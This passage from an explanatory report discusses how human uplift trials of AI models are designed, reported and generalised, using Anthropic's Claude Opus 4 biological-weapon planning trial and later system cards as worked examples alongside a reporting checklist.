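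Researchers should check the interval for the complier effect too, especially if few people used the AI. Microsoft's early intention-to-treat estimate of 3.9% has an interval from about −4% to 11%, which seems to rule out a large gain from offering Copilot. But the interval for developers who took it up runs from about −21% to 65%.

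## Reporting the trial and judging how far its result carries

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so readers also need to know how the researchers ran the trial to judge whether its result is biased and whom it applies to. AI developers publish many of their results in system cards, which describe a new model and how it was tested, but these often leave out basic details of the trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that it is often hard to tell from such documents whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

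### What existing standards cover

Medical researchers use a checklist called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). The 2025 edition has 30 items and a flow diagram showing how many people joined, left and entered the analysis in each arm. An extension from 2020, CONSORT-AI, adds 14 items for medical AI.

| Standard | Written for | Useful for uplift trials | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
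| CONSORT 2025 | Medical trials of any treatment | Registration, assignment, dropout, changes to the plan, data sharing | Nothing specific to AI |
| CONSORT-AI | Medical trials of AI tools | Software version, updates, how people and AI work together | Control participants who use AI on their own |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge | Threat being studied, safeguards switched on, results that would change the conclusion | Random assignment, dropout, contamination |
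| *Principles* | Uplift trials | 33 guidelines, from the first hypothesis to publication | How to report a trial that must stay partly secret |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more useful for uplift trials than its scope suggests. It has an appendix with preliminary guidance on randomised trials, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes it as excluding them. Developers who follow *STREAM* also report how long they had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation.

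The 33 guidelines in the *Principles* fit uplift trials best. However, the *Principles* acknowledge that the guidelines have not been piloted or systematically reviewed by the community, and that no study has checked whether following them improves research. Small teams may also lack the resources to follow them all. One guideline is to put participants' data and all study materials, including AI prompts, in public repositories, which a team studying weapons can't safely do.

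### A checklist for readers

This checklist combines the standards with the problems that uplift trials have run into.

| What the report should give | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|
| 1. A dated plan that names the main outcome | Researchers chose the outcome after seeing the results |
| 2. Every change to the plan, with its date and reason | They moved a pass mark to suit one arm |
| 3. How they assigned people, and who could see the list | Staff steered promising people into one arm |
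| 4. A flow diagram, from invitations to analysis | Enthusiasts refused to join, or strugglers left one arm |
| 5. Who took part and how the team found them | Participants differ from the people the result is meant for |
| 6. AI proficiency before assignment, and any training | Unskilled users made a useful system look useless |
| 7. Exact model versions, settings, tools and filters, with dates | The result mixes several systems |
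| 8. What the control arm could use, and how the team enforced it | A weak control arm inflated uplift |
| 9. The task and the time allowed | The task suits AI unusually well, or nobody had time to finish |
| 10. Pay and bonuses | People had little reason to try, or a good reason to cheat |
| 11. Actual AI use in each arm, including breaches | The arms differed less than the plan intended |
| 12. Who graded the work, what they knew and how often they agreed | Graders rewarded fluent writing or their own expectations |
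| 13. Results for every arm, with clearly labelled margins of error | A large ratio hides a small or uncertain difference |
| 14. The limit on uplift, and when the team set it | The limit was out of reach, or the team chose it afterwards |
| 15. Who paid, and who could block publication | Unwelcome results stayed private |

An item missing from the report doesn't prove that the trial has the related fault, but readers should ask how much that fault could change the conclusion. Missing information about assignment and the control arm is especially serious, because faults there can make AI appear to help when it made no difference.

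### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial of whether the models help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte then graded. The control group had only "basic internet resources", while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic explains elsewhere that it compares AI with the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative.

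| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as an acceptable risk. A ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic still thought the result was too close to rule out dangerous capabilities, and released Opus 4 with stricter ASL-3 protections.

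No model could have reached the upper limit of 5 in this trial, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score with AI would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic doesn't define "raw uplift" in its account of the trial. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the 80% limit was also impossible to reach, since the difference could not exceed 75 percentage points. If it means the score of the group with AI, a score of 80% would have been enough.

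The card also doesn't explain what "± 13%" means, although this changes how certain the result is. The table gives rough 95% confidence intervals for each ratio under three readings:

| If the ± figure is | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation, with nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| A 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| A standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

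All three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to find 2.53 reassuring. Anthropic also concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter protections. The trial supports that conclusion only under the first reading, but Anthropic also had other evidence, such as tests by outside experts. Anthropic discloses that the trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4 than the one it released.

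Anthropic's account of the trial omits six of the 15 checklist items: a plan made in advance, the method of assignment, dropout, AI proficiency, pay and breaches. Anthropic calls the trial "controlled" but doesn't say that it assigned people at random. Other items are incomplete. Readers can't tell whether "basic internet resources" included AI summaries in search results, or whether the graders knew which plans came from people with Claude. Deloitte had updated its marking scheme since an earlier round. Anthropic reports a ratio of 1.53 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the new scheme, which keeps the models comparable, but doesn't explain whether the limits of 2.8 and 5 still suit the new scores.

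Anthropic still published more than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 biology trial in January 2024, so the comparison probably covered only tests of newer models.

### Developers' trials since then

Anthropic has continued to run uplift trials, paying more attention to what skilled people could do. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology uplift trial, and its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists one on creative biology.

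*Section 2*, an online summary of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports another virology trial. Participants with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios, the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

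If the results are taken at face value, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the model it replaced. Differences between the groups of participants could explain that, but they could then also explain part of Mythos Preview's lead. Counts of critical mistakes are hard to compare with the ratios from 2025, so readers can't follow uplift from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview on a single scale.

For some releases, Anthropic relies on comparison with a model it has already assessed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This is a sensible way to save time if the earlier assessment was sound. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, so the two should be compared on that task.

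Anthropic now uses two thresholds for its most capable models. CB-1 covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial copy of the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, places the underlying model below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Its executive summary doesn't cite an uplift trial in support. The card does have a section on "human-run evaluations", but that label could cover expert red-teaming as well as trials.

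Developers can change their thresholds. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for rewording the threshold for new weapons, which it calls a weakening and Anthropic's card called a clarification. The threshold used to cover models that significantly help threat actors, and now covers only those that can substitute for scarce human expertise. The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the old wording as the commentary describes it. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but should report its conclusion under both versions.

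Much of the best published evidence still comes from trials of 2025 models, including the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, RAND's hacking trial and the computer-based biology study with novices. METR's fixed-task pilot used 2026 models but had no arm without AI. The Mythos Preview trials were about protocols and plans. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial in which novices used a 2026 model for laboratory work.

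### Deciding how much to publish

A full report of a weapons trial could help someone do harm. Publishing Deloitte's marking scheme, for example, would give readers an outline of the key steps in acquiring a biological weapon, and separate results for each step would show where AI helps most. Anthropic withholds some results and thresholds because they are sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners.

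A developer has a commercial interest in finding its model safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* compares this with earlier scandals, including one in which the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Honest teams also make mistakes. The *Principles* cite research that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code.

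These arguments conflict less than they seem to. None of the six items missing from the account of the Opus 4 trial would help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic could publish how it assigned participants, what it paid them and how many dropped out, all without revealing anything about biology. The need for secrecy justifies withholding the task materials and marking scheme, but it is a poor reason to leave out the trial's basic design.

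Some of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed favoured tiered access, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. For a weapons trial, the tiers might be:

| Reader | What they could see |
|---|---|
| The public | The trial's design, the number of people in each arm, dropout, breaches and overall scores |
| Vetted researchers | Anonymous results for each participant, the analysis code and a summary of the marking scheme |
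| A government institute or advisory board | The full task, marking scheme, transcripts and threat analysis |

One expert suggested letting an advisory board decide what belongs in each tier. For a trial about bioterrorism, the board might include national security advisers as well as scientists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

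Such a statement is worth little if the developer can veto it. Another expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can secure publishing rights by contract, but a team that depends on the developer for access may not be able to insist on them. The contract should therefore let the outside body publish its overall judgement even if the developer disagrees.

The *Principles* set out four levels of openness: researchers disclose what they did, share their materials, have someone verify them, and let others repeat the analysis or the trial. The first three levels are cumulative, and sharing means making materials available to other researchers. A secret trial therefore can't qualify as verified, even if a government institute has rerun the whole analysis. A version for weapons trials would need to count confidential checks.

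### Applying a result to newer models

Research on AI takes so long that the model tested is often outdated by the time the results appear. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development, examined 741 AI-related research projects in the American Economic Association's trial registry. They were planned to last 11.3 months on average, long enough for more than three generations of models. The count includes older kinds of AI, such as image recognition, but the problem is probably at least as bad for trials of chatbots.

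A positive result usually carries over to newer models better than a null result does. If an assistant helps trainees find errors in accounts, a more capable one will probably help too, unless it refuses more requests or is harder to use. But a newer model might help even where the earlier one didn't, so finding little uplift in a 2025 trial is weak evidence that a 2026 model is safe.

The size of an effect carries over less well than its direction, even with the same model. The *Principles* report that when other teams repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, they typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones. New participants may also be more or less proficient with AI, and what people can do without the tested system changes over time.

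| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the trial on a fixed protocol | A direct estimate for the new model | Costs about as much as the first trial |
| A benchmark calibrated against trials | A quick estimate for each new model | Needs several earlier trials, and fails once models score near the maximum |
| Staggered cohorts | Separates better models from better users | Takes years, and the old model must stay available |
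| Expert forecasts | An estimate before anyone runs a trial | Experts may all be wrong in the same direction |

**Repeating the trial** gives the most trustworthy answer, but testing a new model requires new participants. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers sometimes ask for results with another model as if researchers could just rerun a benchmark. Repetition is more realistic when trials are short. CGD describes an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, in which Fab AI and Google DeepMind tested AI-guided learning with over 1,700 maths students and found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations.

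CGD also suggests adding a third arm with a cheaper model that a government could afford to give everyone. This would show how much of the benefit depends on having the best model, which would help readers judge what an even better one might add. CGD wants a public registry of early results so that people don't have to wait for the finished paper.

**Calibrating a benchmark.** Suppose three assistants score 50, 60 and 70 on a benchmark, and separate accounting trials find uplifts of 8, 14 and 20 percentage points. Uplift rises by 6 points for every ten points on the benchmark, so a new assistant that scores 80 should give an uplift of about 26 points. But with 100 trainees in each arm of each trial, the margin of error on that forecast is about 20 points either way, even if the relationship is a straight line.

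Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Once two models score 98%, the benchmark can't show whether one would help people more. Nor do benchmarks measure changes in how people use AI. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, scores on exam questions did not predict where users would fail.

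**Staggering cohorts.** In this design, researchers recruit a new group every year and randomly assign its members to no AI, a fixed older model or the newest model. The accounting trial might give these success rates:

| Cohort | Web without AI | Older model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30% | 50% | – |
| Second year | 30% | 54% | 68% |

Uplift from the best available model has risen from 20 points to 38. Uplift from the older model has risen by 4 points even though that model hasn't changed, so 4 points of the rise probably come from trainees getting better at using AI. The other 14 come from the newer model. This comparison works only if the team recruits similar people each year, uses a downloaded model as the older one and keeps the tasks out of the models' training data.

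**Asking experts.** Forecasts cost far less than trials, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* already asks developers to predict how models will perform in the near future. But forecasters greatly overestimated how many people with AI would complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. This is only one case, and later forecasters may have learned from it. Researchers can check whether forecasts have improved by collecting them before every trial and publishing them with the results. They can then give more weight to the forecasters who come closest.
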